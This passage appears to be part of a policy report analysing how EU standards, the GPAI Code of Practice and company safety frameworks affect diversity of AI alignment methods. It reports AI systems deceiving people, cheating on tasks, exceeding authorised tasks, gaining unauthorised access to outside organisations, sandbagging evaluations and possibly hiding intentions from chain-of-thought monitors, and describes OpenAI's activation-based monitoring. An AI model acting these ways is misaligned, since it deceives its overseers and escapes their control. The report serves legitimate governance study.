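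Other interests have some power in the committee. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group for the quality and risk management standards. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the inclusiveness group, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU helps to pay for this work. Its grants average €1.37 million a year to ANEC and €366,000 a year to the trade unions, and they cover all standardisation, not only AI. The Commission sends observers to explain the law, but they neither draft nor vote.

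The Commission also defended keeping drafts and minutes secret. It argued that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, so the right to see EU law does not extend to these documents, and that publishing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The argument is legally coherent, but the secrecy keeps outsiders from seeing the drafts while they could still change them.

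The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records the decision of 25 November 2026, in which the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of their work before approving it. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions.

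More openness would help people with unusual safety methods. A researcher who develops a monitor for a model's internal activity is unlikely to sit on a standards committee, and may learn only at the consultation stage that the monitor would earn no credit under a draft test. Industry members are not necessarily hostile to such methods, and their expertise is needed. But the committee works by consensus, and members agree more easily on a practice that most of them already use.

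### How slow revision can fix old practice in place

The Commission first asked for harmonised AI standards in May 2023, and cited EN 18286 almost three and a half years later. ISO and CEN normally review a standard within five years of publication, and a revision then takes more time, so a test written for today's systems could remain in use through many generations of frontier models.

How much the delay matters depends on what the standard specifies. A requirement to investigate serious incidents will make as much sense in 2031 as it does now. A requirement to pass a named benchmark may not, since models can learn to pass it and new kinds of failure can appear that it doesn't cover. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge in general terms that detailed specifications give clearer guidance but become obsolete sooner and are harder to maintain.

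European law helps keep outdated tests in use. A standard gives a presumption of conformity only in the edition the Commission has cited, so a better edition gives none until the Commission cites it too. In the meantime, a developer can get legal certainty from the old test even if its own engineers no longer trust it.

The Commission can restrict or withdraw a standard's citation after a formal objection that the standard does not fully satisfy the law. Only member states and the European Parliament can raise such an objection. A developer that finds a flaw in a harmonised test would have to persuade one of them to object, or persuade the committee to start a revision, and meanwhile its competitors could keep passing the flawed test.

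## Judging the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The EU has no harmonised standard for general-purpose models. Their developers can instead follow a code of practice with separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter (the Code) covers only models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed the Code would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. With so few companies, a clause that changes what two or three of them do changes a large share of the methods in use.

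### From three drafts to a final text

The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to draft the code's three chapters. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting in September 2024, and the experts finished on 10 July 2025, about two months late, after four rounds of comments. Model developers had their own workshops with the experts. Unlike a European standards committee, the experts did not need consensus, and they adopted some rules over the objections of many participants.

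The chairs' independence probably helped unusual safety methods get into the Code. Its examples of safety measures include techniques that give quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour, which researchers have proposed but no leading developer relies on. Yoshua Bengio, one of the chairs, also leads the work on Scientist AI. A committee of companies looking for common ground would have had little reason to include a method that none of them used.

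The drafts grew more detailed and then less so. The first, in November 2024, had 36 pages. The second, a month later, had 66 and attached key performance indicators to the commitments. The chairs presented the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) as a simplification in their opening statement, though it still had 16 commitments on safety and security. The final text has ten such commitments and no performance indicators. The number of commitments is a poor measure of prescriptiveness, since drafters can merge two without dropping anything. Removing the indicators probably mattered more, because an indicator tends to specify the evidence a company must produce as well as the aim.

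Much of the Code's content was already familiar to the industry. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the third draft's safety measures with leading companies' public documents and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. This overlap made the Code easy to adopt, but it also means the drafters built it largely around industry practice in 2025.

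### What each commitment fixes

| Commitment | What the developer must do | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Framework | Write, follow and update a plan for managing systemic risk | The measures in the plan |
| 2. Identification | Consider four named risks and look for others | Which other risks count, and which scenarios to study |
| 3. Analysis | Test the model, model the risk, estimate it and keep monitoring after release | Which tests to run, and whether estimates are numbers or words |
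| 4. Acceptance | Set criteria in advance and proceed only if the risk is acceptable | How much risk is acceptable |
| 5. Safety | Use appropriate measures that withstand attack | The measures |
| 6. Security | Meet 25 listed objectives for protecting the model from theft and sabotage | Substitutes for the listed measures |
| 7. Model report | Justify the release to the EU's AI Office | The form of the argument |
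| 8. Responsibility | Assign four kinds of responsibility for risk, with resources | The structure, though the Code describes one that it presumes to be enough |
| 9. Incidents | Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | How to detect them |
| 10. Records | Keep documents, and publish summaries where needed to reduce risk | How to organise the records |

The four risks the Code names are loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

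The Code is mostly management-based regulation, with a few required results and listed techniques. The phrase "Signatories will" marks a duty, while lists headed "examples" are not binding. The glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, so the items that follow it are compulsory, even though the list is open. Under Measure 3.5, on monitoring after release, a developer must take the listed examples into account but doesn't have to use any of them.

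### The choice of safety method

Measure 5.1 governs alignment methods but doesn't require developers to use any particular one. It requires safety measures to be "appropriate", which includes being sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, and gives eight examples. One is fine-tuning a model to refuse requests, which covers training on both human feedback and written principles. The others are cleaning the training data, filters and monitors, releasing a model in stages, giving safety tools to other companies, safety guarantees, techniques for making groups of AI agents safe, and "other emerging safety mitigations", which include defences against a model that tries to subvert its other safeguards. Interpretability isn't named, but it could come under this last category.

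The robustness requirement leaves developers who publish their models' weights with fewer ways to comply than those who keep their models on their own servers. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove the filter around it, and can often train away its refusals. A developer who publishes weights might therefore have to remove dangerous material from the training data, for example, or withhold the weights at first. This limit follows from the risk itself, since a safeguard doesn't protect anyone from users who can remove it.

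The Code is more specific on security, where each of the 25 objectives comes with at least one listed measure. To reduce the risk that a model copies itself out of the company's systems, for instance, the Code lists sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running software. Measure 6.2 lets a developer use something else if it achieves the same objective. The developer doesn't need permission first, but must explain the substitution in its report to the AI Office. It cannot argue that an objective is misguided, or trade a weakness on one objective for strength on another.

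Recital (f) is weaker than a general equivalence route. In it, signatories recognise that if a developer can show equal or better outcomes "through alternative means that achieve greater efficiency", its innovation should count as advancing the state of the art and merit consideration for wider adoption. Read literally, this leaves out methods that are safer but more expensive. Recitals also guide interpretation but do not create rights, so a developer could cite this one in a dispute but could not rely on it alone. If every developer adopted a successful alternative, the variety of safety methods would fall again.

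The glossary gives firmer protection by defining "appropriate" to cover best practice, the state of the art, and "other more innovative" methods that go beyond it. Because Measure 5.1 requires only appropriate measures, a developer with a new method can argue that it meets the commitment directly. Measure 10.1 requires every signatory to keep a justification on file for the practices it relies on, whether standard or novel, so a company that uses RLHF has to give reasons too. The extra work needed to justify an unlisted method is therefore smaller than under a safe harbour, though reasons for a familiar method are still easier to write.

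The Code also has no approval stage, so a developer can release a model without waiting for the AI Office to respond to its report. The report is due by the time of release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases. In the decision model, this removes most of the cost of a late launch. The developer still risks an objection from the AI Office after release, when it would have to change a product that people are already using.

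Measure 7.1 requires the developer to document the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, which topics it should refuse and what standing instructions it receives. These items suit a chatbot trained to be a helpful assistant but fit some other designs badly. The developer of a system without goals, like Scientist AI, could complete them, but would probably have to describe the system's main safety feature somewhere else.

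### How the Code constrains the assessment of risk

The Code gives developers less freedom in how they assess a model. Under Measure 4.1, a developer sets risk tiers for each systemic risk, such as a level at which a model could guide a beginner through making a known pathogen. The tiers must be measurable and refer to capabilities, and at least one must be above the model's present level. For risks other than the four named ones, a developer may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

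This could disadvantage a developer whose method makes a model harmless without making it less capable. Two models may be equally able to evade human oversight while only one ever tries to. However, tiers "may additionally incorporate" propensities, meaning what a model tends to do, and the developer decides how to use its tiers in judging whether a risk is acceptable. A developer could therefore treat a high tier as acceptable for a model with strong evidence of good behaviour. The clause requires every developer to measure capability, which is sensible in any case, and leaves the choice of alignment method open. A developer with a mathematical bound on the risk would still have to write tiers, but mainly as extra paperwork.

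Appendix 3 is more demanding. Evaluations must be accurate in the test setting, informative about the world outside it, and reproducible. Testers must draw out the model's full abilities at least as well as people who might misuse it could, and must reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms to deceive them. They must also attack the safeguards. Independent outside evaluators must usually take part, unless the developer has searched early and found nobody qualified.

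These rules favour behavioural testing, which means running a model and observing what it does. A developer could submit a proof or an analysis of the network's internal activity as additional evidence, but not in place of these tests. The appendix does allow for interpretability by giving evaluators access to internal activations where appropriate. Every signatory must do behavioural testing, so the requirement doesn't single out developers with unusual methods. It is more likely to lead all signatories to rely on similar tests that miss the same problems.

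Having few qualified evaluators could strengthen that effect. Experts from 19 organisations attended a July 2026 workshop on scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, the European Commission's AI Office reports in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The proposal covers who may test a model and does not prescribe the tests. But if only a handful of organisations score well, and each uses the same tools for every client, much of the industry will share a small set of evaluations, and developers will learn which safety methods do well on them.

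Even so, the Code leaves a good deal of judgement to companies. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, gives an example from OpenAI's report on its GPT-6 Astra model. When the model refused a dangerous task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This is the cautious choice, and OpenAI disclosed it, but another developer could count refusals as failures and report much lower capability. Two companies' results from the same test may therefore not be comparable, even if both follow the Code.

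### The lighter treatment of familiar models

Appendix 2 exempts some models from part of the work. A developer picks a "safe reference model", usually one of its own. A new model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" if it creates no materially different risk scenario, scores no higher on short capability benchmarks apart from negligible or harmless differences, and has no known difference that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk. The developer can then skip the outside evaluation and the free access for independent researchers. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly report updates and the public summary.

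This slightly rewards companies for keeping the safety method they already have, because a developer that replaces human feedback with something new must satisfy itself that the change will not increase the risk. But the wording excludes only differences that increase risk, so a new method does not automatically disqualify a model.

Two features limit how much the exemption reduces the variety of safety methods. The developer needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, which it rarely has for a competitor's system unless the weights are public, so the exemption encourages companies to reuse their own methods more than to copy each other's. It is also useless for models that are clearly more capable than their predecessors, where new safety methods matter most.

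The Code is weaker where it lets a model serve as a reference simply because it went on the market before July 2025, provided there are no reasonable grounds to think it unsafe. Nobody had to assess such a model under the Code first, so old methods have an advantage that no new method can have.

### What "at least state-of-the-art" does

A state-of-the-art clause requires methods at the current forefront without naming them. The Code applies such a clause to the developer's framework, model evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimates, and to the techniques for drawing out a model's abilities and testing its safeguards. Measure 5.1, which covers the safeguards themselves, has no such clause. Recital (a) partly fills the gap. In it, signatories recognise that appropriate measures will "often" have to be at least state of the art. They may use something less advanced only if it conclusively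 rules out the risk.

The effect depends heavily on how the Code defines "state of the art". The glossary defines best practice as what developers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk, and the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Under this definition, a company can't defend a poor test by pointing out that its rivals use it too. A duty to follow best practice would have allowed that defence and turned the habits of a few companies into the legal standard.

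The Code's requirements also become stricter as evaluation methods improve. Suppose one developer publishes a much better way to detect models that deliberately underperform in tests. Under Measure 7.6, other developers may have to update their reports if something undermines their case that a model's risks are acceptable, and the measure lists a material improvement in evaluation methods as an example. They must then reassess the model with techniques at least as good as the published one. They may use a different technique, but adopting the published one is quicker and easier to defend. A better test can spread through the industry in months, while revising a harmonised standard takes years.

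A clause of this kind keeps methods from becoming outdated, but tends to make companies change their methods together. That trade-off is often worthwhile for tests, since a regulator needs comparable results and old tests soon lose their value. It would be worse for alignment methods, because the forefront of alignment research has several directions that nobody can yet rank on one scale. A regulator who tried to rank them would be doing what the US air pollution authorities did when they made companies start from the most stringent control technology available.

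The clause also means that a developer that invents a better evaluation raises the minimum for itself as well as for its competitors, and may have to keep paying for a test it would otherwise have run once. A large company might accept this because the cost is harder for smaller rivals to bear, but a smaller company might keep the evaluation secret.

The developer first judges where the forefront is and records its reasons, which the AI Office can challenge. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code coherently. A cautious company will probably treat whatever the taskforce agrees on as the state of the art. The definition would then move back towards best practice, because the taskforce's members would mostly be describing what they already do.

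### Companies that do not sign

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties come from the AI Act itself. Article 53 requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it and respect copyright. Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. Article 56 sets out how codes of practice are drawn up. A developer that does not follow an approved code must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission assesses.

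Signing the Code gives a developer less legal protection than following a harmonised standard would. Under the Act, only harmonised standards create a presumption of compliance, although Martino Lena describes signing the Code as creating one. A developer can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission can still disagree.

Signing the Code still has considerable practical advantages. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, reports that for signatories the Commission will focus on whether they keep to the Code. Other companies have to explain their own measures and can expect more requests for information. The guidelines suggest that these companies could compare their measures with the Code's in a "gap analysis", which makes the Code the standard of comparison even for companies that rejected it. The Commission may also take commitments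 under the Code into account when it sets fines, which can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* cites two lawyers, Barry Scannell and Leo Moore, who question how voluntary the Code is, noting that a signatory that fell short could still count as acting in good faith. Their objection has force for a company that rejects the Code's whole approach to managing risk, but much less for one that only wants to use an unusual alignment method, because that company can sign and use the method under Measure 5.1.

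The Commission could narrow the alternative route by using Article 56 to give a code "general validity" across the EU. The Act does not spell out the consequences, but on one reading, providers could then comply only by following the code.

The Commission's page lists 21 signatories to the full code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek are absent. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. It is unclear what Meta has offered the Commission instead. If the Commission accepted a very different approach to risk from a company of Meta's size, other developers would learn that they can comply without signing the code.

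xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and must show in its own way that it complies on transparency and copyright. Its choice says little about whether the alternative route works for safety. It does suggest that the safety commitments were not the part of the code that xAI found hardest to accept.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require corrective measures. Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reports that just before the powers took effect, OpenAI set out how its practices matched the Code.

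Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, dates the AI Office's first formal requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler infers that the AI Office expects companies either to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If that is right, the AI Office treats the Code's chapters as what the law requires and lets companies choose only how to meet them. A non-signatory could contest this, because the Act requires compliance with its own articles.

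The first serious test came from two incidents in the summer. In one, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, and in the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office asked both companies for information because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a Commission spokesman had already warned in September that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models.

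Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's account of it. The Code is clearer, because its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, accept that risk management extends to development before a model's release. They also promise to report serious cyberattacks involving their models within five days. But the Code is a way of complying with the Act and cannot extend its scope, so these promises may be hard to enforce if a court reads the Act narrowly.

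By late November the Commission had sent more questions. It asked how many incidents had occurred, how the companies had changed their safety practices, and whether newer models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The last question could affect which safety methods developers choose. Many developers monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. Martino Lena reports that OpenAI found this harder with GPT-6 Astra, released the model anyway and treated its underlying alignment as the main safeguard.

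The Code repeatedly mentions chains of thought, mostly as something to share or monitor where they exist, but it does not require models to have readable ones. If the AI Office responded to the incidents by requiring readable reasoning, it would push developers towards a method that works well today but might fail for all of them at once if models learned to hide their intentions. The Office would still have good reasons to require it, because a developer that gives up one of its few working monitors should show what replaces it.

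So far the public record consists of questions. Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders that calls for evaluations, fines and, where necessary, removal from the market. Its signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to verify those claims. The chairs made a related request in 2025, urging the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and pay enough to attract technical experts. Such experts would also be better able to judge an unfamiliar safety method on its merits.

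### Revision, and interpretation in the meantime

The chairs recommended reviewing the Code regularly, "such as every 2 years", with emergency updates in rare cases and continuing guidance from the AI Office. No formal revision appears to have begun by early December 2026. The original drafting took a little over nine months, so an equally thorough revision would have needed to start around October 2026 to finish by July 2027, but the chairs thought later reviews could be lighter.

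The AI Office is filling in details through guidance, which may affect methods sooner than a new text would. Recital (i) commits signatories to interpret the Code in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the Act. One example is the work on scoring outside evaluators. Another is the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which gives a detailed checklist for assigning responsibilities under Commitment 8. Companies will probably end up with similar committees and risk officers, but this does not reduce the variety of alignment methods. A similar checklist for Measure 5.1 could reduce that variety, since a list of examples could become a list of expected measures without anyone amending the Code.

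Martino Lena proposes a different kind of addition for the next revision, a public list, maintained by the AI Office, of the points at which developers make judgements that science alone can't settle, such as how to count refusals or when to stop testing. Each developer would state what it chose and why, but would remain free to choose. This would make companies easier to compare without restricting their methods, and it would give the regulator some of the data needed to tell whether methods were converging. The list would need open categories so that developers with unusual designs wouldn't have to describe them in terms meant for other designs.

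CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the Code as a minimum standard of practice that may shape expectations worldwide. If other governments copied its evaluation rules, a flaw in them would also affect developers who have never signed the Code.

### Verdict on the Code

The Code's wording does little to push developers towards the same alignment method. A signatory could rely on feedback, filters, interpretability or a guarantee, and would have to give the AI Office much the same kind of explanation whichever it chose. Few clauses in ISO/IEC 42001 or EN 18286 address model safety as directly while leaving the choice of technique as open.

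The Code pushes developers to assess models in the same way, through capability tiers, adversarial testing and a small pool of outside evaluators, all tied to a state of the art that keeps changing. Most of this uniformity is worth accepting, because regulators need to compare models to tell good new methods from bad ones. However, a danger that these tests miss could go unnoticed at every company.

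Its bigger weakness is that it guarantees little. The developer sets the acceptable level of risk, judges whether its safeguards are appropriate and writes the justification. All four companies in Gray Swan's table of cheating by AI agents have signed the safety chapter, yet their models range from almost never cheating to cheating in most runs. The Code lists misalignment with human intent as a source of systemic risk, though such cheating is not one of the four named risks. The wide range in cheating suggests that a customer can infer very little about a model's behavior from the fact that its developer signed. The AI Office could change this by rejecting a weak justification and publishing its reasons, which would show what counts as adequate without prescribing a method.

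## Judging company safety frameworks and the laws built on them

The Code requires its signatories to write a safety framework, but several developers had published one before any law or code required it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have one. California and New York have since written the practice into law. A company that drafts its own framework can fit it to its own safety methods, which should help variety, but it can also write one that only commits it to what it already planned to do.

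### How a framework works

The company describes a dangerous ability that a future model might have, tests its models for that ability, and promises certain safeguards once a model has it. Developers call this description a capability threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and a model that reaches Critical needs them while OpenAI is still developing it.

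OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) classifies a model as Critical for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hard target given only a goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level.

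OpenAI therefore tightened its safeguards more than three weeks before it was sure they were necessary. Acting early is the safer way to apply a threshold, because tests become less conclusive as a model approaches it. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that such judgements were getting harder and more subjective than it liked (Anthropic, 2026). It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

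### What the current versions fix

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. It sets thresholds called "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. OpenAI's current framework is version 2, from April 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
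|---|---|---|---|
| **Result** | A "strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely (a recommendation to the whole industry) | Safeguards that reduce the risk of severe harm enough | Control of severe risks once a model reaches a critical level |
| **Test** | Mostly open | Mostly open | A duty to check for critical levels throughout a model's life, with the choice of test mostly open |
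| **Technique** | Classifiers, access controls and attack testing, in the company's own plan | Examples of safeguards | Security levels for protecting a model's weights |

Anthropic's policy is the most unusual of these because it has separate standards for the industry and for Anthropic. For models that could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon, the policy recommends that any developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This recommendation specifies a result, and a developer could use any method to argue for it.

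Anthropic's plan for itself is more technical. The company promises to keep its classifiers, a kind of filter, at least as robust as the first ones it used for this purpose. It also promises access controls, attack testing and rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses. The plan contains a small equivalence route, because Anthropic may change the details if it judges the new measures to be equally robust or better.

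Anthropic gives numbers for one threshold. It will treat AI research as automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI contributions plausibly double the pace of progress. Progress compounds, so doubling the pace means squaring a year's growth. If developers normally gain a factor of three from more computing power and another three from better algorithms, a normal year brings a ninefold increase and a year at double the pace brings a 9 × 9, or 81-fold, increase. Even with these numbers, the measurement will be inexact, because someone has to estimate how fast the field would have moved without AI's help.

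OpenAI leaves even more to its own later judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the new text clearer than the original on how tests and safeguards fit together, but criticizes it for mostly not specifying how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. Two teams at the company could therefore follow the same text and demand very different evidence that a safeguard works.

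### How far the frameworks have converged

METR found that the companies' frameworks share the same components, including capability thresholds, protection of model weights, safeguards on release and conditions for stopping. However, it lists version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so its comparison predates the largest recent difference between the companies, Anthropic's decision to separate its own plans from its recommendations to the industry.

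Leading companies also draw on many of the same safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, describes the mitigations common among its members, which include filtering dangerous material out of training data, making a model "unlearn" it afterwards, running classifiers and monitoring users. A model that has never learned how to make a nerve agent fails differently from one that can explain how but has a filter to block the answer, so a company that uses both methods has some variety. But most leading companies could end up with the same combination.

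Legal duties have made companies' lists of risks more alike. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as a danger, but the 2025 version dropped it. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how it meets California's law and the EU Code. This document has tiers for the Code's four named risks, including harmful manipulation, so a danger that OpenAI had removed from its own framework came back because of the rules.

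METR's *Published company policies* offers example drafts to companies writing a framework. METR stresses that these are illustrations, not recommendations, but a small company with no policy staff will probably start from a respected evaluator's draft. That is mostly a gain for a company's first framework, since it might otherwise have none.

The most promising form of convergence is towards structured arguments about risk. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* supports its assessment of misaligned models with eight numbered claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. It treats a full safety case as an aspiration, because new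 abilities make the safety of AI harder to argue for than that of aircraft or reactors.

An argument of this kind can include evidence from any safety method, but it is easier to make for methods the company has used before. Anthropic argues, in part, that experience with its earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the new ones. A company that had just replaced its training method could rely less on its past models and would need more evidence of other kinds. An assessor should probably accept this asymmetry, because a track record is some evidence of safety, but should not accept a track record in place of tests of the new model.

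### Whether frameworks freeze methods

If written frameworks locked companies into old methods, successive versions would look much the same. They don't.

| Developer | Versions | Period | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | September 2023 to July 2026 | About 4 months |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | May 2024 to April 2026 | About 8 months |
| OpenAI | 2, with a third in preparation | December 2023 to April 2025 | 16 months |

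Some revisions were tiny, but others changed the thresholds. In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two levels and added one for models that could help state weapons programmes. In May 2026 it rewrote its threshold for novel weapons. Google DeepMind announced new risk domains in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). Seven months later it merged its misalignment domain with its machine-learning research domain, and added another kind of capability level and a stricter security standard (*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*).

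Anthropic has also changed its requirements for tests and its goals for safeguards. Its first policy required a safety buffer based on a sixfold increase in scale, so that tests would give warning before a model became dangerous. A year later the company conceded that its techniques could not predict that far ahead with confidence. Its goals for safeguards now change within months. In February 2026 it aimed, by January 2027, to find weaknesses in its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October with an automated system and removed it from the list.

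OpenAI, by contrast, changed its methods without changing the text of its safety framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new monitoring system OpenAI built after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Detectors read the model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning it has written down. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot dismiss the alarm within 30 minutes, they are supposed to stop the activity. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers.

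No edition of the framework had required OpenAI to build detectors of this kind, and OpenAI did not need an assessor's permission to build them. It also paused reinforcement learning on its next models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Eleven days after the first announcement about Astra, OpenAI conceded that it needed a broader approach than the existing framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the framework dated from 2023.

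These histories are strong evidence that self-written frameworks don't stop companies from changing their methods, but weaker evidence of variety, because companies can all change in the same direction. For example, the detectors are a new layer at OpenAI, but if they work, its competitors will copy them.

### A new target for behaviour, and a model that failed

Two decisions at OpenAI in autumn 2026 were more about how its models behave than what they can do. The first, reported by Reuters on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, was to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

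A company that writes its own standard can therefore still fail it, at considerable cost. The decision also shows that capability thresholds leave out how a model tends to behave, which is where GPT-6.1 Astra failed. All three areas in the Preparedness Framework concern what a model is able to do. In November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. The behaviour of the company's most advanced models can evidently change within a couple of months. The shelved model has no score on the same tests, so the result doesn't show how much better the successor is or which method made the difference.

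The second decision changed the target, OpenAI's Model Spec, which is its public description of how its models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also retired much of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI reasoned that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. This is close to the Robens committee's case for replacing detailed regulations with general duties.

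OpenAI's revision affects methods because a developer can grade answers against a detailed rule more easily than against a value, so OpenAI is exploring ways to train models to understand why the principles matter. A law requiring developers to train models on a list of specific rules would have hindered this work. But the revision also makes OpenAI's approach more like that of Anthropic, which already shapes its models with a public constitution, so a change of method at one company can reduce variety across the industry.

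### The freedom to choose an easy standard

A company that is free to revise its framework quickly is also free to weaken it. In 2024 Anthropic found that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It explained that rushing tests makes them worse, which is plausible. In May 2025 it narrowed its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as employees with unusual access and skill. Eight days later it applied that standard to a new model, Claude Opus 4. Both changes may have been sensible, but no outsider had the power to block them.

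The largest change came in February 2026, with version 3 of Anthropic's policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy set out packages of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the next package in place in time. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3 keeps only the plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, and turns the more demanding standard into advice for the industry.

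Anthropic's reason is that the world's risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stops and the others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research at the frontier. The argument is serious, and Anthropic promises to keep to the stricter standard in some situations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so. OpenAI's framework also lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But every leading developer can make the same argument about the others, and if they all do, none of them is bound by its strictest promises.

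The same revision was better for variety, though. The old safety levels tied each threshold to a package of measures. Under the new recommendations, developers should give a strong argument that a model is safe, but they can decide how to make it safe. Anthropic acknowledges the drawback that one company's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. It concludes that third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate, probably under national regulation.

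Google DeepMind's framework has the same weakness. According to the assessment of version 3.1, the new capability levels and stricter security are improvements, but the new governance section is thin and the whole framework still depends on internal judgement. Even a company that revises its thresholds in good faith may be the wrong body to decide whether it has met them.

### What California and New York require

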